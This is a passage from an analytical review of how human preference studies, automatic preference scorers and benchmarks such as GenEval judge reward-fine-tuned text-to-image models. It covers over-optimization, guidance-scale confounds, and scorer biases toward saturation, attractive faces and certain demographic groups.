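| FLUX | 0.289 | 22.67 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
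| DRaFT | 0.296 | 22.93 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

The four methods that directly maximized HPSv2.1 raised both that score and PickScore, which was held out. The PickScore gains correspond to predicted win rates of 53% to 59% over FLUX. Yet all four methods produced a smaller share of images graded excellent overall. PickScore therefore did not reveal the problem, perhaps because it shares some of HPSv2.1's errors.

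The comparison between Direct-Align and SRPO is the most informative because they share an optimizer, a base model and an underlying scorer. Their average PickScores differ by 0.01, which predicts an even split, but raters gave the top grade to 3.9% of Direct-Align's images and 29.4% of SRPO's. SRPO achieved this without any rise in HPSv2.1.

These results establish that higher scores did not produce more excellent images, but they are weaker evidence that the four methods made FLUX worse. If ratings of the same prompt largely repeat each other, the study has closer to 500 independent observations per model than 2,500. The interval around FLUX's 5.3% would then run from about 3% to 7%, and most of the declines would fall within it. Counting only top grades also misses any improvement from "fail" to "good". Shen and colleagues acknowledge that DanceGRPO can improve aesthetic quality, although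 it often adds excessive gloss and hard edges.

SRPO's lead is far too large to be explained by sampling error, but the test suited it. Its reward favored realism, and the annotators had learned to look for four qualities that included realism and rich detail. Raters who prefer stylized illustration might have graded the same images differently. Shen and colleagues also had to write their own code for ReFL and DRaFT, so the results may not show those methods at their best.

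### One fine-tuned model against another

Many studies compare a new method only with an older one. *Step Back to Move Forward* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RA-GRPO, which sometimes moves a partly generated image one step back towards noise during training and has the model denoise it again. A randomized pairwise study on 360 samples compared FLUX.1-dev trained with RA-GRPO to the same model trained with DanceGRPO. People preferred RA-GRPO's images in 73.1% of judgements for prompt alignment, 69.4% for image quality and 67.9% for aesthetics.

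Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that RA-GRPO scored higher on average than DanceGRPO on all five scorers they used, whichever reward they trained on. With HPSv2.1 as the reward, RA-GRPO averaged 0.378 on that scorer and DanceGRPO 0.359. The method that people preferred therefore also had the higher average scores. The researchers nevertheless present the study as evidence against trusting scores, because some of RA-GRPO's more natural-looking examples scored slightly lower than DanceGRPO's.

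The size of the study is harder to judge. None of the three percentages equals a whole number of wins out of 360, so there cannot have been exactly 360 judgements. The description omits the number of raters and which of the three training rewards was used for the images.

People preferred RA-GRPO's images to DanceGRPO's in 69% of comparisons, but they may not prefer them to those of the original FLUX model. If FLUX also beat DanceGRPO in 69% of comparisons, RA-GRPO would be no improvement on the model it started from. Including FLUX in the human comparison would have tested this directly. Automatic scores are mixed. After training on HPSv2.1, RA-GRPO had the same unscaled PickScore as FLUX (0.230) but a higher ImageReward score (1.42 against 1.13).

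### When PickScore falls and people approve

Human ratings can also improve while a common scorer declines. In *FOCUS*, Bill, Simsar and Hofmann (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 to handle prompts with several subjects, which models often merge or leave out. Their objective rewards the model for keeping different subjects apart in its attention maps, which indicate where in the image each word has its effect. It uses no preference scorer. They also fine-tuned the models on three older attention-based objectives, Attend&Excite, CONFORM and Divide&Bind.

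Fifty people made 2,000 comparisons across all versions, choosing the image that better matched the prompt. The win rates below, for Stable Diffusion 3.5, compare each version with all the others combined, not just the base model.

| Version | PickScore | ImageReward | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCUS | 22.64 | 1.450 | 57% |
| Attend&Excite | 22.84 | 1.446 | 56% |
| CONFORM | 22.60 | 1.378 | 49% |
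| Divide&Bind | 22.34 | 1.352 | 48% |
| Base model | 22.69 | 1.318 | 39% |

All four fine-tuned versions had a higher human win rate than the base model, but three had a lower PickScore. ImageReward ranked all five versions in the same order as people did. This fits the finding by Kasaei and colleagues that ImageReward follows prompt alignment more closely than PickScore does.

If the comparisons were spread evenly, each version took part in only about 200, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points. The gap between 57% and 39% is convincing, but the order of versions with similar win rates is not. On FLUX.1, the FOCUS version won 54% and the base model 51%, which is not a clear difference. A second ranking of the same FLUX.1 votes, by Elo rating, put CONFORM first, which also suggests that the votes are very noisy. Bill and colleagues also chose the strength of each objective using a combined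 score that included PickScore and ImageReward, so neither scorer was completely independent of the result.

*MARBLE* reports a second case, in which 20 raters scored the new model higher for image quality than a competitor whose PickScore was almost a full point higher. They also rated the new model higher for prompt alignment, at 4.63 out of 5 compared with 4.26. A third model, which Zhao and colleagues trained on a simple weighted sum of the five rewards, came last with 3.60 for alignment and 2.79 for quality.

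Zhao and colleagues then calculated the Pearson correlation between each metric and the ratings of the individual images. This correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

| Metric | With prompt alignment | With image quality |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| ImageReward | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.33 | 0.36 |
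| PickScore | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| CLIPScore | 0.09 | 0.00 |

These correlations come from 90 images, 30 from each of three models. The interval for the correlation between HPSv2.1 and image quality runs from about 0.53 to 0.76. For PickScore it runs from −0.04 to 0.36, so PickScore may have had no relation to perceived quality in this set. The metrics in the middle of the table differ too little to be ranked.

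HPSv2.1 leads even though it is a later version of one of the training scorers, and the theory of over-optimization would suggest that such a scorer becomes less reliable after training. Its lead may partly reflect differences between the models. The 90 images came from three models that differed widely in quality, and HPSv2.1 ranked those models in the same order as the raters did. A metric that only separated the models in this order could achieve a substantial correlation. Separate correlations for each model's 30 images would show whether HPSv2.1 also ranks better images above worse ones from the same model.

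The 30 images from each model were also a random sample, and nothing indicates that the prompts were the same across models. One model may therefore have had easier prompts by chance. Zhao and colleagues claim no statistical significance for the ratings and present them as a complement to the automatic metrics.

### A peak in preference as the penalty loosens

In *ROCM*, Shekhar and Zhang (2025) make the sharpest claim about over-optimization in images. They fine-tuned a consistency model, a generator that needs only a few steps, by passing the scorer's gradient back through all eight steps. They varied β, the strength of the KL penalty, and compared the resulting models after 10,000 training iterations.

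With a large β, the reward model's predicted preference nearly matched actual human preference. As β fell, both rose, but the prediction rose faster. At β = 0.0001, human preference peaked and then declined while the prediction kept rising. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in language models.

Shekhar and Zhang call their curve actual human preference, but they do not say who rated the images, how many comparisons there were or how large the uncertainty was. The only human study they describe is a separate one. If it were clear that people had made the judgements, the curve would be the most direct evidence of its kind for images. Until more is known about how they obtained it, the curve supports the theory but does not confirm it.

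In that separate study, ten participants compared 300 pairs of images from ROCM and RLCM, an earlier method that trains consistency models by reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same four scorers in turn. People preferred ROCM overall and for visual appeal, but its advantage in prompt alignment was modest. They noticed improvements mainly in the qualities that the scorer measured. The two methods were almost equal on alignment when the reward was Aesthetic Score, which ignores the prompt, and on visual appeal when it was CLIPScore, which measures only the match with the prompt.

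Other scorers provide some indirect support for the KL penalty. After training on HPSv2, the model with the penalty had an average PickScore of 21.69, compared with 21.29 for the model without it. This gap predicts that people would choose the penalized model's image 60% of the time, but Shekhar and Zhang did not compare these two models with human raters.

### The studies side by side

The table gives one main comparison from each study, with PickScore on its usual scale. A dash marks a missing figure.

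| Fine-tuned model and opponent | Training scorer | Human study | Change in scores | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL against Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ImageReward | 466 prompts | – | 58.8% win rate |
| Diffusion-DPO against Stable Diffusion XL | None, human choices | About 1,600 prompts, 5 votes each | – | About 70% of prompts |
| Diffusion-DRO against Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2, to choose examples | 60 prompts, 35 votes each | PickScore +0.90 | 75% of prompts |
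| DanceGRPO against FLUX | HPSv2.1 | 13 people, 500 prompts | HPSv2.1 +0.008, PickScore +0.13 | Excellent images: 5.3% to 3.7% |
| SRPO against FLUX | Difference between two HPSv2.1 scores | Same study | HPSv2.1 unchanged, PickScore +0.37 | Excellent images: 5.3% to 29.4% |
| RA-GRPO against DanceGRPO | Unclear | 360 samples | Higher on all five scorers | 69.4% win rate for quality |
| FOCUS against Stable Diffusion 3.5 | None, attention maps | 50 people, 2,000 comparisons in all | PickScore −0.05, ImageReward +0.13 | 57%, base model 39% |
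| MARBLE against a model trained in stages | Five rewards | 20 people, 30 images per model | PickScore −0.97 | Quality 4.41 against 3.58 |
| ROCM against RLCM | Four scorers, one at a time | 10 people, 300 pairs | Higher on most held-out scorers | Preferred overall |

The human results can be compared by direction but not averaged, because a win rate, a share of prompts won by majority and a share of top grades measure different things. People favoured SRPO, FOCUS and MARBLE although HPSv2.1 had stayed level or PickScore was lower, and they favoured Diffusion-DRO although its average CLIPScore fell slightly. In contrast, both of DanceGRPO's scores in the table rose, but fewer of its images received the top grade.

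### Who ran the tests

In each of these studies, the method's developers organized the evaluation, and their method came out ahead. The results can still be true, since developers naturally publish methods that work, and several used blind comparisons with outside raters. But the developers also chose the prompts, the question raters answered, the models to compare against and the version of their own model to test.

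A method often gets worse results when people other than its developers test it. ReFL won 59% of comparisons in its developers' study but received fewer top grades than the base model in the study by Shen and colleagues. RAFT and reward weighting succeeded in their developers' experiments, but Xu and colleagues found that neither was better than the base model. They suggest that the original tests used narrower and simpler prompts. The base models and training settings also differed, so these reversals do not prove bias, but they suggest that a human win rate applies to one set-up rather than to the method in general.

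In a small study, a model can win by chance. If people had no preference between two models, the new one would still win at least 34 of 60 prompts about 18% of the time. If the true win rate were 52% and developers published only when their model won at least 34 prompts, the published studies would report an average win rate of about 60%. Nobody knows how many unsuccessful studies remain unpublished, but this kind of selection would inflate the reported gains even if every study were conducted honestly.

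Developers have less reason to hide the failures of competing methods than their own, so most published evidence that reward scores rose without a gain in human preference concerns somebody else's method. The evaluating team may not have tuned that method as carefully as its own. Published results may therefore overstate both successes and failures. An independent group could avoid both problems by testing the released weights of several fine-tuned models against their base models on new prompts.

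### Base model, scorer or length of training?

ReFL, Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-DRO improved the results of versions of Stable Diffusion in human evaluations, but the four methods that maximized HPSv2.1 directly did not produce more excellent images with FLUX. One explanation is that older models make many mistakes that even a crude scorer can detect, such as missing objects and malformed bodies. Once a model rarely makes them, a rise in the score has to come from finer differences, where the scorer's errors matter more. Results from Hong and colleagues weakly support this explanation, since training on HPSv2 helped their small model and slightly hurt the larger one on a benchmark graded by GPT-4o.

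The base model cannot be the whole explanation, because SRPO brought a large gain on FLUX. The studies of FLUX also used different algorithms, scorers and raters from those of the older models. In *FOCUS*, Bill and colleagues applied the same objective to two base models, which makes the comparison cleaner. The fine-tuned version led the base model by 18 points on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and by 3 points on FLUX.1. The difference between these leads is only just larger than chance would explain, and *FOCUS* did not use a preference scorer.

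The results for Aesthetic Score and CLIPScore in *ROCM* indicate that the choice of scorer influences which qualities improve. How training uses the scorer can matter even more. Direct-Align and SRPO both used HPSv2.1 but received very different human ratings. Shen and colleagues also repeated SRPO with PickScore and with plain CLIP. PickScore gave visual quality similar to HPSv2.1's, while CLIP, which is not trained on human preferences, brought only limited improvement.

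It may also matter which part of the generation process the training changes. In a test on 200 prompts, Shen and colleagues used Direct-Align with PickScore to train three versions of FLUX: one on the noisiest quarter of the process, one on the least noisy quarter and one on all of it. For each prompt, annotators marked the worst of the three images if any looked oversaturated, too smooth or lacking in detail. They marked the version trained on the least noisy quarter significantly more often. ReFL and DRaFT train mainly on these late, less noisy steps, which settle colour and texture but leave the composition largely unchanged.

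Limited evidence suggests that win rates fall with longer training. RAFT's win rate fell from 50% to 31% to 21% over three rounds, with the same scorer and base model throughout. Loosening the KL penalty in *ROCM* reportedly had a similar effect, because it lets the model move further in the same number of iterations. Neither experiment followed a modern method such as Flow-GRPO or DanceGRPO through a single run.

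To find the peak in such a run, researchers would need to save the model at regular intervals and have the same people compare each version with the base model on the same prompts. Detecting a win rate of 55% would take about 780 independent pairs per version, or 7,800 for ten versions. Without these comparisons, a developer who keeps the version with the highest training score may end up with one trained well past the point where people liked the images best.

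## Which visual features do preference scorers overvalue?

Preference scorers tend to give higher scores to images with strong colours and to portraits of attractive people. Some also favour particular demographic groups or sexualized images. The evidence that they undervalue fine detail is weaker. In several of these cases, people seem to prefer the same images, which makes it harder to decide what counts as an error.

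### Classifier-free guidance

Much of the evidence on colour comes from experiments with classifier-free guidance, the technique whose strength the guidance scale sets. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current image twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The sampler then combines the two predictions:

prediction used = ε(empty) + ω · [ε(prompt) − ε(empty)]

Here ω is the guidance scale. At ω = 1, the sampler uses the prediction made with the prompt, and at higher values it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. If one number in the prediction is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, the sampler uses 0.75 at a scale of 5.5 and 2.20 at a scale of 20. High scales also produce oversaturated colours and artifacts.

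*Guidance Matters* (2026) tests how scorers respond to guidance scale by using HPSv2 to score Stable Diffusion XL images of an astronaut riding a horse, generated at four guidance scales. The scores here are multiplied by 100.

| Guidance scale | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | 31.45 |
| 10 | 32.23 |
| 15 | 32.57 |
| 20 | 32.60 |

The score kept rising with the guidance scale even as the image became oversaturated. On prompts from Pick-a-Pic, most metrics, including HPSv2 and ImageReward, also rose as the scale increased from 5.5 to 20. PickScore and Aesthetic Score did not follow this pattern. Raising the scale from 5.5 to 8.3 increased the average PickScore only from 22.50 to 22.61, which gives the higher scale a predicted win rate of 53% under the Bradley–Terry formula.

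Part of the rise in the other scores may reflect better prompt alignment. On a separate benchmark, OneIG-Bench, raising the scale from 5.5 to 10 improved the model's prompt alignment from 0.564 to 0.594, though its diversity fell from 0.440 to 0.404. To isolate colour, the researchers changed only the saturation of 20 real photographs. HPSv2 and ImageReward each rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them. Better prompt alignment can't explain this, because the content of each photograph stayed the same.

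### Eight methods at matched guidance

Researchers have proposed many refinements of classifier-free guidance and supported them with higher preference scores. *Guidance Matters* tests whether these gains exceed what a higher guidance scale would have achieved. Let d be the difference ε(prompt) − ε(empty), and let m be the prediction that a new method uses. The difference m − ε(empty) has one part that points along d, as plain guidance does, and another at right angles to it. The length of the first part relative to d gives the effective guidance scale:

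effective scale = ⟨m − ε(empty), d⟩ / ‖d‖²

The researchers averaged this value over all steps, then ran plain guidance at that scale and compared the images again. They tested seven existing methods and one of their own, called TDG. The table shows how often each method's image scored higher than the plain-guidance image on the 3,200 prompts of HPSv2's benchmark. The five metrics are HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore, Aesthetic Score and CLIPScore.

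| Method | Effective scale | HPSv2, against scale 5.5 | HPSv2, at matched scale | Five metrics, against scale 5.5 | Five metrics, at matched scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.4 | 91% | 72% | 70% | 62% |
| CFG++ | 9.1 | 83% | 66% | 61% | 53% |
| SAG | 7.4 | 80% | 64% | 60% | 53% |
| PAG | 6.0 | 68% | 65% | 53% | 51% |
| SEG | 6.1 | 70% | 66% | 52% | 49% |
| TDG | 8.3 | 67% | 47% | 56% | 48% |
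| FreeU | 7.4 | 63% | 50% | 47% | 42% |
| APG | 13.3 | 18% | 19% | 41% | 41% |

At the same guidance scale, only Z-Sampling kept a clear lead on average. On HPSv2, several other methods also gained more than higher guidance alone would explain, but less than their original win rates suggested.

The researchers built TDG to demonstrate the problem. It replaces a random half of the prompt's tokens with empty ones, makes a third prediction from this weakened prompt and mixes it with the usual two. They chose its settings by searching for the highest HPSv2 win rate. TDG won 67% of comparisons with standard guidance, but only 47% when the guidance scales were matched. Under the newer HPSv3, TDG's win rate on Pick-a-Pic prompts also fell, from 59% to 49%.

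These comparisons show that a higher guidance scale gives most of TDG's gain in score. No people took part, so the comparisons don't show whether people liked the images better. People may well prefer a scale of 8 to one of 5.5. If so, TDG gives them something they want, but they could also get it by changing that one setting.

The figures for APG also call for caution. APG reduces oversaturation, and the researchers attribute its low win rates to the scorers' bias toward saturated images. On Pick-a-Pic, however, they report that APG won only 20% of comparisons on HPSv2 but had a higher average score than standard guidance (28.70 against 28.51). Both figures can be correct only if a few large wins outweighed many small losses.

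### The same shift in a model's weights

All eight methods change how a trained model samples images without changing its weights. Reward fine-tuning can build a similar change into the weights. If a scorer gives saturated images higher scores, training on it makes strong colours more likely. This would fit the oversaturated images that Hong and colleagues got from training on HPSv2, and perhaps the gloss and hard edges that DanceGRPO added to FLUX. But *Guidance Matters* did not test any fine-tuned models.

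Raising the guidance scale of Stable Diffusion XL from 5.5 to 15 increased its average HPSv2 score by 0.008 on the unmultiplied scale. In the study by Shen and colleagues, fine-tuning FLUX with DanceGRPO raised its HPSv2.1 score by the same amount. A gain of this size can therefore come from changing one sampling setting. The base models and scorer versions differ, so the comparison does not prove that the two gains have the same cause.

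A fine-tuned model may score higher than its base model because training had an effect similar to raising the guidance scale. Using the same guidance scale for both models does not rule this out. Applying the effective-scale formula to the fine-tuned model's own predictions with and without the prompt would not help either, because it would return the scale the user had set. A developer could test this explanation by generating images from the base model at several guidance scales and comparing the fine-tuned model with the highest-scoring version. If the base model reached the same score at a higher scale, the training might have added little that the scorer can measure.

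### Do people like vivid colours too?

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Vivid to Be Real?* that most image generators produce images with stronger saturation and contrast than real photographs, even when the prompt asks for realism. They also increased the saturation of real photographs and reported that PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv3 and MPS gave the unnaturally vivid versions higher scores.

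For a larger test, they collected 189,490 photographs, captioned them with a vision-language model, and generated six images from each caption at guidance scales from 7.5 to 30. They assumed that the photograph was the most realistic image and that the generated images became less realistic as the scale increased. The table shows how often each scorer gave a higher score to the more realistic image in a pair, based on 5,000 pairs of each kind. Fang and colleagues trained one of the scorers, CFM, on sequences like these.

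| | Photograph and generated image | Generated images at neighbouring scales |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 42.7% | 44.3% |
| MPS | 46.2% | 44.4% |
| PickScore | 48.5% | 51.4% |
| HPSv3 | 58.3% | 57.5% |
| CFM | 80.1% | 83.6% |

These results suggest a weaker bias than the experiment with altered photographs does. ImageReward and MPS gave the image with the higher guidance scale a better score about 56% of the time, PickScore did so at close to chance, and HPSv3 did so less than half the time. PickScore's result is consistent with the experiments in *Guidance Matters*, where its scores barely changed with the guidance scale. CFM's lead is to be expected because it was trained on the same ordering that the test used.

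The preference scores also track realism to some extent. Trained annotators rated 6,690 images for colour realism and related qualities, with three people rating each image. The Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.63 for ImageReward, 0.71 for PickScore and 0.74 for HPSv3, compared with 0.85 for CFM.

Fang and colleagues write that human ratings, too, often favour exaggerated saturation and contrast, but their annotators judged realism instead of preference, so the study does not test this claim. Psychology research supports a milder version. Lin, Mottaghi and Shams (2024), in *The effects of color and saturation on the enjoyment of real-life images*, found that people enjoyed pleasant photographs more when their colours were more saturated. They propose that each kind of image has an optimal saturation level, partly because people also value a natural look. Research reviewed in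 *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* (2020) also indicates that Western adults prefer saturated colours as long as they are not too vivid, and that people have preferred slightly more colourful versions of digital images to the originals.

If people's liking peaks at some level of saturation, a scorer that rewards increases up to that level matches their taste. It errs if it keeps rewarding increases past the peak, as in the made-up saturation example. HPSv2's rise up to a guidance scale of 20 suggests such an error but doesn't prove it. Having people rate the same images at many levels of saturation would show where their liking peaks and whether each scorer's ratings peak there too.

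Whether a high score is an error also depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for a documentary photograph and gets a postcard-like image may find it attractive but be unable to use it. A high score for that image is an error of prompt alignment, even if most people would prefer it. A model trained with a preference scorer can still avoid this problem. SRPO, which relies on HPSv2.1, had the highest colour fidelity of the generators that Fang and colleagues tested, though they measured this with CFM.

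### Attractive faces

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports a clearer case of scorers inheriting a human bias. Its 47 participants ranked sets of four faces, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by aesthetic preference, and then rated how attractive each face was. They believed that a model had generated all the faces, but half were real photographs.

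Among the real photographs, people tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, even when asked about fidelity (p = 0.0018). The effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. People ranked the faces before rating their attractiveness, so they may have rated a face as more attractive because they had just ranked it highly. A sharper or better-lit photograph can also make a face look more attractive.

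To test what preference scorers respond to, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 portraits, changing one of 40 attributes at a time by varying amounts. Of the 40 attributes, "attractive" correlated most strongly with the scores from HPSv2.1, PickScore, HPSv3 and MPS, at 0.68, 0.64, 0.52 and 0.49 respectively. For ImageReward the correlation was only 0.30, possibly because its annotators' instructions put less weight on personal taste.

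Whether favouring attractive faces is an error depends on what the score is for. If people vote for attractive faces, a scorer that favours them predicts the votes correctly. But the score is misleading as a measure of image quality, because a more attractive subject does not make a photograph technically better. Mannering and colleagues also found that generation guided by preference scorers could override prompts that explicitly asked for an unattractive face, which is an error whatever the score is for.

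An ordinary human study might not reveal the problem. In a simulated leaderboard based on the participants' rankings, attractive generated faces scored 124 Elo points higher than less attractive real ones, a win rate of about 67%. A fine-tuned model could therefore earn a higher human win rate on portraits just by making faces more attractive.

### Does extra detail lower the score?

Vivid colours and attractive faces can make a score too high. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP make the opposite mistake with richly detailed images. They divide the information in an image v into the part it shares with the prompt t, written I(v;t), and everything else, I(v|t). They then approximate CLIP's score as

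I(v;t) / √(I(t) · [I(v;t) + I(v|t)])

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and two images each show all of it. The plainer image adds 5 units and scores 4 / √(4 × 9) = 0.67. The richer one adds 12 and scores 4 / √(4 × 16) = 0.50. The extra detail lowers the score even though the image shows everything in the prompt. The formula is only an analogy, because CLIP compares two vectors and does not measure information in this sense.

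Ba and colleagues had a language model add detail to 800 short prompts, then generated images from both versions of each prompt with six models. They report that, for every model, average CLIP, BLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore scores were lower for the images from the longer prompts, while the average Aesthetic Score, which ignores the prompt, was higher.

The declines were mostly small. PickScore fell by between 0.02 and 0.29 points, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would choose the more detailed image 43% to 49% of the time. The largest drop occurred on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model, which does not fit the explanation well because the penalty should grow as models produce richer images. An old model may depict the subject less accurately when the prompt is long, in which case a lower score is correct. People did not vote on these images, so it is an assumption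 that the detailed versions are better.

The same assumption affects a second test. Ba and colleagues took pairs from Pick-a-Pic in which users had chosen one image, and added a third image that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had made from a more detailed prompt. They labelled this third image the best. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with that label, and how often with the users' real choices. Their proposed scorer, ICT-HP, multiplies a score for whether the image contains what the prompt describes by a score for its appearance.

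| | Detailed image above the users' choice | Users' choice above the rejected image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 52.8% | 64.3% |
| ImageReward | 58.0% | 64.6% |
| HPSv2 | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| PickScore | 75.4% | 74.8% |
| ICT-HP | 100% | 66.4% |

PickScore and HPSv2 usually scored the detailed image higher, so a strong penalty on detail seems unlikely. A small penalty is still possible, because the newer generator's images may also have been better in other ways that outweighed it. ICT-HP beats PickScore only on the assumed labels, and is about eight points less accurate on the choices people actually made.

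Ba and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on several scorers. Training on PickScore added detail, although they had expected older scorers to push such a strong model towards sparse images. The training also distorted style and colour, and the share of objects with the right colour on GenEval fell from 80% to 74%.

Ten annotators compared some of the fine-tuned models on 300 prompts. The version trained on ICT-HP won 67.3% of comparisons with the base model and 71.4% with the version trained on PickScore. A version trained only on the score for the image's look won 70.9% and 61.7% against the same two models. The annotators therefore liked what the new scorers rewarded, whether or not the theory behind those scorers is right.

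The annotators did not compare the PickScore version directly with the base model, and indirect estimates of its win rate against that model conflict. The Bradley–Terry formula gives 45% when applied to the results for ICT-HP and 60% when applied to the results for the other new version.

### Race, gender and sexualized images

Scores can also depend on who appears in a picture. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored sets of images that differed mainly in a person's apparent race or gender. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest. The order was the same for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest", so these scorers were not simply matching White faces with positive words. When a prompt named an occupation, the scorers tended to give higher scores to images of the gender that makes up most of that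 occupation's US workforce.

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested how such differences affect generated images by optimizing the starting noise of three one-step generators for 100 iterations to raise each score. They began with noise that produced a person of a known apparent race, and used prompts that did not mention race, such as a photo of a doctor working in a hospital. A CLIP-based classifier labelled the person's apparent race before and after optimization. The table shows the share of images that started with an Asian, Black or Latino person and were labelled White after optimization, averaged over the three groups. The control reward depends only on fine texture in the image and uses no training data.

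| Reward | Relabelled as White |
|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 89% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| CLIP | 36% |
| PickScore | 21% |
| Control | 20% |

The control shows that optimization of any kind changes some labels. Compared with the control, HPSv2 and ImageReward have a very large effect and PickScore has almost none. The classifier makes mistakes, and changes in lighting could influence it, but such errors are unlikely to explain a difference of more than 50 points.

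With prompts for full-body photos of people in everyday situations, optimizing PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. It also increased visible skin, again more for women. These were the largest increases among the scorers tested.

Abdel Magid and colleagues did not change the generators' weights, so their results show which direction a scorer pushes an image, but not what a fine-tuned model will produce. Evidence from fine-tuning agrees with their results. Jena and colleagues saw more sexual images after training on PickScore than after training on HPSv2, even for prompts that did not ask for them. They attribute this to the many sexual prompts in Pick-a-Pic.

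Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced demographic bias from human preference data to a fine-tuned video model. Both Pick-a-Pic and HPSv2's dataset contained uneven preferences between men and women and a strong preference for images of White people. Scorers trained on these datasets amplified the imbalance. Cai and colleagues then fine-tuned the video model using HPSv2, HPSv2.1 and PickScore, and prompted it with 42 everyday activities, such as a person baking cookies. When a scorer favoured men or women, training on it shifted the people in the videos towards that gender. Vision-language models assigned the labels, so the measured shifts depend on those models' accuracy.

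Like the loss of variety, such a shift is invisible to a rater who compares two images at a time, because a picture of a White male doctor may be a good response to a prompt for a doctor.

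## How does the choice of benchmark change the reported improvement?

A fine-tuned model can appear to have improved greatly or hardly at all, depending on the benchmark and the baseline. Zhao and colleagues list results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, including a version trained with Flow-GRPO on GenEval, an automatic benchmark of prompt alignment. They compare this version with the base model, run with and without classifier-free guidance.

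| | Base, no guidance | Base, with guidance | Trained on GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | 20.51 | 22.34 | 22.51 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.204 | 0.279 | 0.274 |
| ImageReward | −0.58 | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.13 | 5.36 | 5.32 |

The fine-tuned model's GenEval score is 0.32 higher than that of the base model with guidance and 0.71 higher than that of the same model without guidance. More than half of the larger gain comes from switching guidance on. The preference scores depend even more on the baseline. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the fine-tuned model's PickScore predicts a win rate of 88% over the unguided base model but only 54% over the guided one. Its HPSv2.1 score is 0.070 higher than the unguided base model's but 0.005 lower than the guided one's.

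### The starting point of a headline figure

In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure their main reported gain from the lower of two starting points, the base model without guidance. Their abstract reports that the GenEval score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 steps and guidance to reach 0.95. Their results table shows that the base model scores 0.63 with guidance, so guidance alone would account for 0.39 of the 0.74 gain.

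DiffusionNFT scores finished images, adds noise to them, and trains the network to move its predictions towards the high-scoring images and away from the low-scoring ones. The ideal result is the old prediction plus a multiple of the difference between better and worse images. Classifier-free guidance has the same form, but the difference it multiplies is the prompt's effect on the prediction. Zheng and colleagues therefore argue that training can replace guidance, which is why they started without it, and their results support this. Without guidance, the fine-tuned model also needs one run of the network per step instead of two.

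The 0.24 figure is thus a fair starting point for measuring how much the training changed the network, but it poorly reflects how well Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium follows prompts in normal use, where guidance is on by default. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) also switches guidance off in all its experiments. This treats the competing training methods equally, but any gain over the base model then includes whatever guidance would have added. Readers can spot this problem by checking whether the results table has a row for the base model with guidance.

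### How GenEval scores an image

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, filled short templates with random objects, colours, numbers and positions to make 553 prompts. The prompts fall into six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colour, position, and two objects with different colours. The object names come from the 80 classes of COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. Scoring works as follows:

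1. An object detector trained on COCO outlines every object that it recognizes with a confidence of at least 0.3. For counting prompts the threshold is 0.9, because at lower confidence the detector tends to find too many copies.
2. For counting, the program compares the number of detected objects with the number in the prompt.
3. For colour, it crops the image to the object, replaces the background with grey and has CLIP choose among the basic colour names.
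4. For position, it compares the centres of the two objects' bounding boxes, which must be a minimum distance apart.
5. The image scores 1 if every element is right and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the average of the six task averages.

Nothing in this procedure measures how good the image looks, so a higher GenEval score is a gain in prompt alignment at most.

On 1,200 images from the time of its release, GenEval agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. When all five annotators agreed on an image, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues also reported that holes in an object can cause errors in the colour check, that overlapping objects of the same type can merge into one box, and that the detector has trouble with clip art and other simple drawings.

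### GenEval's scores for recent models are too low

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with human judgement for eight models released since 2022. Each model made one image per prompt, and three annotators judged whether the image matched the prompt. Six of the models also made a second set from longer, rewritten prompts, for a total of 23,226 annotations. The table shows the percentage of images judged correct with the original prompts.

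| Model | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
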